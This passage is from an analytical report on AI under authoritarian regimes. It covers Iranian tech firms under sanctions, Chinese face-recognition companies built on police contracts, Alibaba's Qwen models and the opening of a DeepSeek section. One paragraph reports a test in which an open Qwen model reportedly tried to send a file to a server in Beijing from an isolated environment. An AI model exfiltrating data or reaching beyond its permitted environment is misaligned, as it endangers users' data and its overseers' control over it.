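Some evidence suggests that fear has reduced investment. The founders wrote that political pressure had killed the motivation of young professionals, and Mahdi Ghodsi, an economist in Vienna, told the Washington Post that cases like Divar's drive capital out of other private companies. Hamid Mohammadi's $857,000 investment in Didar, a company adding AI to its customer-management software, was certainly too small to attract much attention. But Digikala was investing heavily in infrastructure in 2020, and Divar grew until nearly half the country used it. Neither company acted as if it was trying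 to avoid attention, at least until the pressure increased. The owner of a tourism start-up told Iran International that the government had become tougher on independent companies after the 2022 protests.

### Sanctions, war and shutdowns

Sanctions explain the timing of foreign investment better than property rights do. Iran's courts were no more independent in 2016 than in 2019. Yet after the 2015 nuclear deal eased sanctions, foreign executives filled Tehran's hotels and IIIC invested in Digikala. They came even though hardliners were calling start-ups vehicles of enemy infiltration and Iran had imprisoned Nizar Zakka, a Lebanese technology expert with US residency (Çelik 2017, *Keeping the competition out*). After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Pomegranate wrote that they had all but eliminated cross-border deals.

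Sanctions also trapped investors who were already in Iran. MTN took $1 billion out before sanctions returned. By March 2026 it still had about 2 billion rand (over $100 million) stuck there and wanted to leave, but its chief executive said sanctions made a sale impossible, according to TechCentral. For MTN's shareholders, the financial effect was much like a seizure, although American policy caused it.

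Sanctions, though, help explain the insiders' power. *Beyond the IRGC* (2025), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that repeated sanctions have strengthened the Guards and the revolutionary foundations, which control the most important parts of the economy. A founder who cannot sell to foreigners has to find a buyer at home, and the buyers with the most cash tend to have ties to the state. Clingendael expects the war that Israel and the United States launched in early 2026 to increase the Guards' economic weight further.

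The war hurt the companies directly. The National (2026) reported that Digikala laid off 200 people, 3 percent of its workforce, and cited economic uncertainty. In August Donald Trump said he had set no timetable for ending the war.

Iran's rulers chose the internet shutdowns themselves. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberties, cut the country's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100 in 2026, according to Radio Farda. The restrictions and the rising cost of access are damaging research, Novak (2026) writes in *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future*. The article appeared on an opposition site, but its claim is plausible because AI researchers depend on foreign papers, software and model weights. Lawmakers are also considering a new bill that would limit access further, according to RFE/RL's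 *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

The chip embargo alone rules out a frontier lab in Iran. Even if the courts protected property perfectly, a founder could not buy enough chips for a training run like Grok 4's. Insecure property could better explain the lack of a smaller lab, since a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take fewer than 1,200 H100s for 100 days, and a determined, well-connected buyer might be able to smuggle that many. This explanation is still an inference, because in their published complaints the founders describe arrests, blocked listings and departing staff, but do not mention any AI project that an owner abandoned out of fear.

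## Chinese face-recognition firms: police contracts as a source of innovation

Iran's security services mostly made life harder for technology companies, while China's police have also been important customers for face recognition, AI software that matches a face in a picture or video to a person. The best-known firms are Megvii, which three Tsinghua University graduates founded in 2011, and SenseTime, which grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2014. Economists have used data on face-recognition firms to test whether an autocrat's demand can promote innovation. Their results are the strongest statistical evidence against Kiselev's rule that technology stagnates under a small ruling circle.

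### When a ruler's purchases help

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other under two conditions. The technology has to help the ruler keep power, and the ruler's purchases have to lead to innovation for other customers too. Riot shields meet the first condition but not the second, because a company learns little from making them that it can use in products for other customers. Face recognition may meet both, because software that tracks a suspect through a crowd can be adapted to track a shopper through a store.

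Under the first condition, the ruler expects the technology to strengthen the regime, so he lacks the motive for blocking it that Acemoglu and Robinson described. In a footnote, Beraja and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the ruler's continuing demand might also protect the owners. A government that wants a company's future software has a reason not to ruin the company, which would make its promise not to expropriate more credible.

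### Unrest, contracts and the weather

The study combines three sets of records. The first is a list of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a global database built from news reports. The second contains nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The researchers matched these to 7,837 face-recognition firms and found that 1,095 had won at least one contract from the police or another security agency. The third is the industry ministry's register of new software and major upgrades.

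The first and third sets have obvious weaknesses. The first relies on news reports, which China censors. The researchers argue that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and their counts of unrest are close to Radio Free Asia's. For the third, they hand-labelled 13,000 software products by intended customer and trained a neural network to label the rest. The network was right only 72 percent of the time, so the totals are more reliable than the split between government and commercial products.

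The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. A simple comparison between prefectures would be misleading, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras even if neither caused the other.

The researchers then used the weather as a natural experiment. Thunder can keep people at home, but it should not otherwise affect how much software the police buy. They took 18 daily weather measurements and used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. If police purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, a local boom is unlikely to explain the increase.

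| Effect | Using all recorded unrest | Using unrest predicted from the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest on police AI purchases in the next quarter | 0.20 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of unrest | 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations more |
| Police AI already bought on later unrest | – | One standard deviation more AI weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter |
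| First police contract on a firm's software over two years | 10.7 more products, including 3.5 for government and 5.1 for commercial buyers | 9.3 more products, including 3.1 for government and 3.7 for commercial buyers |

(The software totals also include general products with no clear customer. The last row covers contracts from prefectures with above-median unrest in the previous quarter.)

### How large the effects are

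The first effect is clear but modest. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest a quarter and signed 1.7 police AI contracts, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 3.5. One more episode therefore adds about

0.20 × 3.5 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 0.04 contracts.

At that rate, 2.4 episodes add 0.09 contracts, about 5 percent of the average. The weather-based estimate is roughly double, at 10 percent, but it depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple estimate. Most police purchases would probably have happened without any unrest in the previous quarter.

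The second effect, that of the software on protests, is harder to measure because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. Comparing places with and without it could therefore make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more face-recognition software. The effect shrank by more than half where they had bought both software and high-resolution cameras. AI bought by schools, banks and hospitals made no clear difference, which is some evidence that the police software itself mattered. But the police did not buy it at random, so they may also have changed their methods in ways the data do not record.

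The third effect matters most for innovation. The average firm had registered 22 products before its first contract, so 10.7 more in two years is an increase of nearly half. Firms that won these contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. But police contracts might go to well-connected companies, so the researchers also compared their effect with that of contracts from other public bodies in the same troubled prefectures. Police contracts led to 9.8 more products than the other contracts did, including 5.5 more for commercial buyers.

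Those figures fall to 4.0 and 2.0 when adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, and neither is then statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers consider this adjustment too strict, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. When they made the same adjustment using unrest predicted from the weather, the figures were 4.1 and 1.6, both statistically significant. The commercial gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, somewhere between 1.5 and 5.5 products over two years.

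Police contracts also made firms 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only about 1 percent of firms with such contracts exported, so the result depends on very few companies.

Contracts from calmer prefectures seem to have helped firms about as much. The researchers found that commercial innovation was no lower after contracts from troubled prefectures, and if anything slightly higher. Together with the small first effect, this suggests that police demand promoted innovation whether or not a protest had prompted the purchase. Democracies can promote innovation in the same way, and the researchers compare China's purchases with the US military research that led to the internet.

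### Police video as an input

A police contract brings a firm money and a reputation, and may also bring data. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, far more than most companies could collect. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked how much such data helped firms develop products for other customers.

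In theory, police contracts could either help or hinder a firm's commercial innovation. A firm can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both police and commercial products. But police work also takes up engineers' time, which might leave fewer people to write software for shops.

To separate the value of data from the other benefits, they compared two groups of firms whose first government contracts all came from the police. One group worked for police in prefectures with an above-median number of new surveillance cameras per person, and the other for police in prefectures with fewer. The first group probably had access to much more video.

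Three years after the contract, the firms with more data had produced 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20 percent of the pre-contract average, and 2.9 more government products. So the extra police work did not crowd out commercial work. The firms with less data also grew, registering 5.8 more commercial products after their contracts, which suggests that data was only part of the benefit.

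The number of cameras is an imperfect measure of the video each firm received or was allowed to reuse, which the researchers could not observe. Firms working in camera-rich prefectures were also older and better funded. But the two groups had been growing at similar rates before their contracts, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for firms' age, funding and earlier output.

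### From face recognition to language models

Software registrations are weak evidence of whether a country can lead in AI, because an upgrade to a shop's camera system counts as one product, just as a new language model would. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products they count are "micro-inventions", small improvements to an existing technology. Still, the industry as a whole was close to the frontier. They cite a US government test of face-recognition accuracy in which Chinese firms took the first four places.

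Chinese and Russian firms together held five of the top ten places in that ranking, and Russia's police had also used face recognition against protesters. Yet Russia's language models lag well behind China's, so a state's demand for surveillance can produce good surveillance software without producing a frontier lab.

Language models meet the first condition less clearly than face recognition does. Police use face recognition to identify people. Language models can also serve the government, by helping censors read millions of posts or filling social media with official messages, but any user can write persuasive criticism of the government with one. A government may therefore want the technology and still restrict it, as China does with its content rules.

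The second condition is also weaker. Language models learn mainly from text and code, much of it freely available online, so street video is less useful for training them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) expected China to lead if progress depended mostly on large datasets. If progress required new ideas, they expected the United States to keep its lead, because censorship and control discourage creative research. They wrote before ChatGPT, when most people associated China's data advantage with cameras and phone apps. Since then, progress has depended on new methods and compute as well as data, and government surveillance supplies only the data.

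Noam Yuchtman, who co-wrote the study, warns in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that reinforcing autocracy "can be really bad for innovation in other ways". Talented people may leave such a country, foreign investors may avoid it, and an economy that concentrates on tools of repression may neglect other technologies. The study found no sign that police contracts held back other face-recognition firms, but it did not examine other kinds of AI. Yuchtman considers it an open question how much progress in one kind helps another. His co-author Martin Beraja told MIT News in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that their findings do not contradict the evidence that democracy promotes growth.

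### What happened to SenseTime and Megvii

The US government caused SenseTime's and Megvii's problem with foreign investors. In October 2019 the Commerce Department placed both firms on its Entity List, along with their rival Yitu and the camera maker Hikvision, accusing them of helping China repress Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. American companies then needed a licence to sell them American technology. Yandex's news service also led to foreign sanctions because it served the Russian state.

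Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong two months before the sanctions, but that application lapsed, and the company withdrew a second one, in Shanghai, in 2024. Yitu gave up its attempt to list in Shanghai in 2021. CloudWalk, another face-recognition firm under American sanctions, listed there in 2022 but was still losing money two years later. Hikvision, which the state controls, remained very profitable, earning about 12 billion yuan in 2024. It sells cameras as well as software, so it had less need to find a new business when language models arrived.

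SenseTime relied on legal systems outside mainland China: it was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong. Its early backers included Alibaba and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In December 2021, days before its planned listing, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million later that month, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds. The US ban reduced the number of potential buyers for the company's shares, even though the Chinese government had taken nothing from its owners.

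After ChatGPT appeared, SenseTime moved quickly into generative AI (models that produce text, images or video). The figures in the table are in billions of yuan and draw on Yicai's *China’s SenseTime Sinks Despite Shrinking First-Half Loss 21% on Generative AI Services*, Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 29)* (2025) and SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

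| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Generative AI revenue | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Computer vision revenue | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net profit or loss | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 |

Computer vision, which includes face recognition, now brings in only 17 percent of SenseTime's revenue. The company has kept growing, and in November it reported revenue of 3.8 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 30 percent (SenseTime 2026).

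SenseTime's 2026 profit, its first since listing, came more from the stock market than from customers. The Standard's *China’s SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) attributes it partly to a rally in the price of AI assets. SenseTime recorded 2.1 billion yuan in other gains, mostly from investments and the disposal of subsidiaries. Without them, its operating profit of 0.9 billion yuan would have been a loss of nearly 1.2 billion. The company also cut research spending by 17 percent.

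Many of SenseTime's customers pay very late. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏* (2026) reports that the company had been owed 3.26 billion yuan for more than three years, which exceeds its revenue for the first half of the year. Nearly half of its 2021 revenue came from city-management systems, so local governments probably owe a good part of this money. If so, a state can weaken a supplier without seizing it, by taking the software and delaying payment. The argument about protective demand leaves out this version of the hold-up problem.

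SenseTime has nevertheless had more resources than some companies that overtook it. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $400 million, nearly four times Z.ai's for the whole year, yet Z.ai, not SenseTime, has a near-frontier language model. By August 2026 SenseTime operated 48,000 petaflops of computing power, equivalent to 48,000 H100s if the figure uses the same precision as the earlier H100 estimates. That many H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in two and a half days and one the size of Grok 4's in about ten months, though many of SenseTime's chips are busy serving customers.

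SenseTime's experience with cameras seems to have helped it most with image generation. The company says its SenseNova U1 Pro is behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 models on one public ranking of image generators. It chose to compare its smaller model for office work with the cheaper models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, not with their best.

American sanctions may explain some of the gap in language models. Chinese rivals that were not on the Entity List could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022. But SenseTime said when it went public that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing subsidiary, so they may have hurt its reputation more than its access to chips.

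Some people from face-recognition firms have done better in language models than the companies they came from. Yan Junjie left a senior post at SenseTime to found MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The same month, Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, became chairman of StepFun, a language-model lab in Shanghai. Both men gained experience of building AI products and managing researchers in face recognition, and police contracts helped pay for that work. But MiniMax found a very different market, and before its listing it earned most of its revenue outside mainland China, largely from consumer apps.

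## Alibaba: from the 2020 crackdown to the Qwen models

Alibaba could pay for AI research without police contracts because it had hundreds of millions of shoppers. Jack Ma and 17 co-founders started the company in Hangzhou in 1999, and its marketplaces came to dominate Chinese online retail. The Chinese government then halted a record share sale by Alibaba's financial affiliate and fined Alibaba itself $2.8 billion. Kiselev's argument implies that a company treated this way would hold back on investment, but Alibaba has spent more on AI since the crackdown than it ever did before. It now trains Qwen, the family of models that Yandex and several other Russian companies have adapted.

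### A Cayman parent for a Chinese company

In the late 1990s Chinese law classed internet companies as media and barred foreigners from owning them, and hardly anyone in China would finance a start-up. American lawyers got around the ban with a structure called the variable interest entity, as the journalist Sebastian Mallaby explained to The Wire China.

Foreign investors buy shares in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China. Chinese citizens own a separate company that holds the internet licences. Contracts between the two Chinese companies pass the licensed company's profits to the subsidiary as fees or loan payments, give the subsidiary the owners' voting rights, and let it buy their shares if the law ever allows this. The foreign shareholders therefore receive the profits of a business that their company does not legally own.

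Chinese officials never approved this structure. Mallaby says they looked at draft documents and returned them without comment, and that investors took the silence as consent because they were risking fairly small sums. That silence committed the government to even less than a promise would have. But by 2014, when Alibaba raised $25 billion in New York, so many Chinese companies used the structure that banning it would have hurt China too.

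The Cayman company also helped Alibaba hire, because it could offer share options, which were almost unknown in China. Alibaba used them to recruit John Wu, a leading engineer at Yahoo. Joe Tsai, now its chairman, gave up a salary of $700,000 a year for one of $600 plus options. Cayman law and a foreign stock exchange made it easier for recruits like these to believe that their shares would one day be worth something.

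Borrowed law did not fully protect investors. In 2011 Yahoo disclosed that Ma had moved Alipay, the payments business, out of Alibaba and into a Chinese company that he controlled. Ma argued that central bank rules required Alipay to be Chinese-owned. Yahoo and SoftBank, which together owned most of Alibaba, negotiated compensation but did not get the business back. Shareholders still have limited power over the company. Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), a results announcement, warns that a partnership of senior managers has special rights to nominate directors.

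### Did Hong Kong supply the missing courts?

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, argues in Project Syndicate that China succeeded by giving entrepreneurs access to good institutions elsewhere, above all in Hong Kong. His main example is the computer maker Lenovo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Lenovo in 1984, but a Hong Kong firm invested HK$900,000 ($115,000) in a joint venture with the company in 1988, and Lenovo sold shares on the Hong Kong exchange in 1994. Huang believes Lenovo could not have developed as it did with the same engineers and state banks but without Hong Kong.

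Huang also cites a 2018 count in which nine of the world's 20 largest technology companies were Chinese. Six of the nine, including Alibaba and Baidu, had ties to companies registered in Hong Kong or overseas. Huang classifies the other three, Tencent, Xiaomi and Ant Group, as fully domestic. This understates the evidence for his theory, because the parent companies of Tencent and Xiaomi are both registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong.

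The count shows that companies often used foreign law, but not that they wanted it for the courts. They needed an overseas parent to accept foreign money, and mainland exchanges long refused to list companies that had not yet made a profit. Companies without an overseas parent are a better test. Huawei is registered in Shenzhen, belongs to its employees and has never sold shares to the public. CATL became the world's largest battery maker while listed only in Shenzhen. DeepSeek's founder funded his lab himself.

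These companies had other sources of money, such as early sales, bank loans or a rich founder. An internet start-up in 1999 had none of these and needed investors who would wait years for a return. Huang's argument is convincing for such start-ups, which included most of the Chinese internet giants, but it does not show that advanced technology in general requires borrowed law.

His forecast has been less accurate so far. He wrote that Hong Kong's 2020 national security law had gutted the territory's legal autonomy and that China would soon feel the effects. But in 2026 Z.ai and MiniMax both listed there, and Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, applied for a Hong Kong listing in November. Investors may no longer expect independent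 judgments in political cases but still expect them in commercial ones.

### The crackdown

On 24 October 2020 Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. Ant Group, which grew out of Alipay, was about to sell $34 billion of shares, then the largest offering ever planned.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to start |
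| 24 December 2020 | The competition regulator opens an investigation into Alibaba |
| 10 April 2021 | The regulator fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China |
| January 2023 | Ma gives up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from over 50 percent to about 6 percent |
| July 2023 | Financial regulators fine Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) and signal that their campaign is over |

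Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months after the suspension and later spent long periods abroad, including in Japan. He had retired as Alibaba's chairman in 2019, so the company did not lose its manager.

The regulators had real grounds for acting. Alibaba had forced merchants to choose between its marketplaces and its rivals', a practice that competition authorities elsewhere would also punish. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2 percent of its lending on its own books, which left banks with most of the risk. But officials had known about Ant's lending for years and had already approved the share sale when they stopped it ten days after Ma's speech.

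Alibaba's share price gives a rough measure of what the uncertainty cost. Its New York shares fell by about 8 percent on the day of the suspension and 13 percent on the day the investigation opened. Together, these drops erased around $160 billion in market value, more than 50 times the eventual fine. Part of the first drop reflected Alibaba's one-third stake in Ant. On the first trading day after the fine, the shares rose by about 9 percent. Investors seem to have worried less about the $2.8 billion fine than about not knowing what the government would demand next.

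By the definition used here, the fine was not expropriation, because Alibaba had broken a published law and kept its business. Ma's loss of control over Ant is closer to expropriation. He kept his economic interest, but Ant's July 2023 share buyback valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Tighter lending rules would have lowered that value under any government, so only part of the loss came from offending officials.

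The state also acquired formal power inside some companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) notes that state entities obtained board seats during the crackdown. They typically did so by buying 1 percent of a subsidiary, with rights far beyond those of an ordinary small shareholder. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought such a stake in the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and appointed one of its three directors. In January 2023 another state-backed investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary that runs media services. A Chinese state director can influence daily decisions about content, whereas Sberbank's golden share in Yandex could block a sale. The Chinese stakes have mostly been in media businesses, and Alibaba's cloud and model divisions are outside that subsidiary.

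### What happened to start-ups

A widely quoted figure suggests that the crackdown nearly wiped out Chinese entrepreneurship. In 2024 the Financial Times published data from the Chinese research company IT Juzi showing that the number of start-ups founded per year fell 98 percent, from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023.

Critics replied that such databases are slow to add young companies. Many start-ups are noticed only when they raise money or attract press attention, which can take years. Suppose 10,000 companies start every year, and each year a database adds 1,000 from every earlier year's group. It will list 6,000 companies from the group that started six years ago but only 1,000 from the group that started one year ago. The number of new companies would appear to have fallen by 83 percent, even though the same number started each year.

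Such a delay would explain a sixfold fall, but IT Juzi's figures fell 43-fold. Start-ups may also have become harder to find because fewer were raising money, which would itself be a sign of trouble. The number of start-ups probably did fall, but 98 percent is not a reliable measure of how much.

Investment figures avoid some of this problem because a funding round has a date, but they are volatile. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese AI start-ups' share of worldwide equity funding jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share. In the first quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50 percent lower than a year earlier. The crackdown had ended well over a year before, and DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide admiration, so slow growth and American limits on investment in China must explain some of the weakness.

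A convincing estimate would have to compare industries that regulators targeted with similar ones they left alone. Even that comparison would miss an effect Mallaby describes. Investors who have seen the government destroy one business start asking what officials will think of the next, including in industries no regulator has touched. In his example, investors might reject a marketplace for hiring programmers because it could draw engineers away from companies the government favours. But in 2022 he thought that a "silent majority" of Western investors in China was still investing.

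### Why the government changed course

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese policy. Leaders tighten control when they think the country is ahead in technology, and loosen it to encourage growth when they think it is behind. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4 percent and Chinese firms led in face recognition, so a crackdown seemed low-risk. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Protests against pandemic lockdowns added to the pressure.

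The most public sign of the reversal came on 17 February 2025, when Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, near the founders of Huawei and the carmaker BYD, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended. A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent over the previous ten years.

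A law to promote the private economy took effect on 20 May 2025. It formally gives private and state companies equal legal status, protects entrepreneurs' property and personal rights, and restricts local officials from using police powers to extract money from companies in other provinces. The last rule addresses a real abuse and could help small businesses, since the central government has its own reasons to discipline local officials. The law does much less to protect Alibaba from the central government, because the Communist Party controls the courts that interpret it and the legislature that can change it. It is therefore not the kind of credible commitment that lenders to the English government got after 1688.

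### Tests that a chatbot must pass

The new approach also shaped China's rules for language models. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft requiring developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and output, a standard no developer could have met. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese scholars criticised it in public and Baidu lobbied against it in private. The final version, published in July, was softer.

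A company that offers a model to the Chinese public must first register it with the regulator and pass safety tests. The technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to socialist values and state power. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every political topic. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

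The clearest evidence that regulation set Alibaba back is from 2023, when the company presented its first Qwen chatbot in April but could not open it to the general public until September. Five months was a long delay when the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by about seven months. The rules delayed research less, because they cover services for the Chinese public. Alibaba published the weights of a small Qwen model in August, before the chatbot opened.

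Approvals then became much faster. The regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. These figures are evidence of an efficient process, but they leave out developers who gave up or never applied. Preparing the tests and filters costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one, so the rules probably favour Alibaba over a start-up. They have not stopped Chinese labs from staying close to the frontier.

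Singer and Sheehan suggest that the regulator is relatively tolerant of chatbots because a chatbot gives its answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. An occasional forbidden answer about Tiananmen is therefore less dangerous to the party than a forbidden post on the social networks it already controls. This may be less true of AI agents that can post and organise online by themselves.

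### Where Qwen stands

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, as Сизов notes. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports mixed results. The model scored 75.7 on a test of long software projects, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but on a harder version of Terminal-Bench it scored 48.5, well behind Claude (59.6) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 (67.2). Alibaba also said it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at coding, but Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2. Qwen is a near-frontier lab, though not clearly the best in China.

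Alibaba has not published Qwen4-Max's weights, although it says it will release smaller versions. Yandex and the other Russian companies that build on Qwen can therefore no longer start from Alibaba's best model.

In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Alibaba then added safety training to Qwen4-Max. Whatever caused the incident, it gives foreign customers reason to worry about state access to their data, the same concern Kiselev described for Russian companies.

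Qwen has also lost its best-known researcher, Lin Junyang, who led the models' development and resigned in March 2026. He had long favoured open weights, and Alibaba was doubting that policy around the time he left, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Chinese outlet Phoenix. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised to keep the policy and spend more on research. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reports that, after several reorganisations, the company put another senior researcher, Dayiheng Liu, in charge. In late November Alibaba denied an online report that Zhou Hao, who leads the later stages of Qwen's training, had also left, and said it would sue the publisher (TechNode, *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026)).

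Lin's next step is encouraging for Chinese AI, though not for Alibaba. He founded Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai with money from two large venture capital firms and from Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reports that another investor was a 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government. By November, investors had valued the company at $5 billion (TechNode, *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation*, 2026). Unlike the Soviet researchers Frey described, Lin could leave to try a different idea, and a city government helped pay for it.

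### Shopping profits and server bills

Alibaba pays for all this mainly with its own money. In the third quarter of 2026, its shopping businesses made an adjusted operating profit of 38.9 billion yuan ($5.7 billion) (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). The cloud division made another 8.8 billion, and its revenue grew by 53 percent. The division that trains Qwen and runs its apps lost 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion.

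Alibaba's capital spending has run far ahead of its 2025 plan of 380 billion yuan over three years, which is about 32 billion a quarter if spread evenly. It spent 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, a total of $17 billion. That would pay for almost three data centres of the size needed to train Grok 4 in 2025, though Alibaba also uses its servers for cloud customers.

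Its operations no longer produce enough cash to cover this. Alibaba had 73.9 billion yuan left over after investment in the year to March 2025 and was 46.6 billion short the following year, partly because it was also subsidising fast deliveries. It was short by another 79 billion in the next six months. At that rate, the 475 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments that Alibaba held in June 2026 would last about three years. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

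New US chip rules have made the plan less certain. Wu lowered his target for cloud growth in 2027 to between 30 and 45 percent and said Alibaba might also reduce its goal of 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). By then, Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43 percent in 2026. That makes its share options less attractive to researchers, who can get cheaper options with more room to grow at a start-up like Lin's.

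### Why Alibaba invested anyway

Alibaba was already investing before the promises of 2025, so belief in those promises does not explain its investment well. It launched Qwen in April 2023, three months before regulators finished with Ant. In the last quarter of 2024, before Xi's meeting with the entrepreneurs, its capital spending was about 32 billion yuan, more than three times the level of a year earlier. The meeting may have encouraged the company to announce a larger plan.

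Alibaba might also have invested in AI because the state needs what it builds. Suppose its existing businesses are worth 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that another crackdown will destroy a quarter of that value. The expected loss is 5. If an AI lab costs 10 and will earn only 8 from customers, it is not worth building for those earnings alone. But if the government would be reluctant to harm a company that runs a leading lab, and the chance of a crackdown falls to 10 percent, the expected loss drops to 2.5. The lab is then worth building, because it loses 2 but reduces the expected loss from a crackdown by 2.5. The lab makes the rest of the company safer, unlike in the Iranian example, where each new data centre increased the danger to the others.

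Alibaba's chips fit this explanation best. According to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026), Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on processors from T-Head. Caixin reports that Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its additional AI computing power after 2027. Because China cannot buy enough Nvidia chips, its government has a strong reason to protect one of the few companies that can design a substitute. American export controls have therefore made Alibaba's property in China somewhat safer, even though they have hurt its business.

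But ordinary commercial reasons may have been enough. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were making similar investments without needing to please Beijing, and a cloud company that ignored AI would have lost customers to Tencent and ByteDance. Wu says spending on AI computing can pay for itself within three years. If so, political risk matters less than in the earlier data-centre example. An owner who needed the same total return after three years instead of five could accept an annual seizure risk of about 10 percent, up from 6.

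The evidence suggests that commercial demand and the state's need mattered most, and the promises much less. The state's need protects Alibaba only while it lasts, and it does not protect everyone at the company or everything they might want to do. In 2026, for example, Beijing tightened its limits on foreign investment in AI companies and on researchers' travel. Singer and Sheehan's cycle also suggests that the danger would grow if Chinese labs took the lead, because the government last cracked down on Alibaba when it believed that China had caught up.

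## DeepSeek: a lab paid for by its founder, then by outside and state investors

Alibaba paid for Qwen with profits from its shopping business, while DeepSeek, a far smaller company also based in Hangzhou, paid for its first models with profits from a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of the city's Zhejiang University, started High-Flyer with friends in 2015. The fund uses machine learning to trade Chinese shares, so Liang was buying AI chips and hiring AI researchers years before ChatGPT appeared. He founded DeepSeek in 2023. In January 2025 the lab published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's best released model on tests of mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips.

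### Three years without outside money

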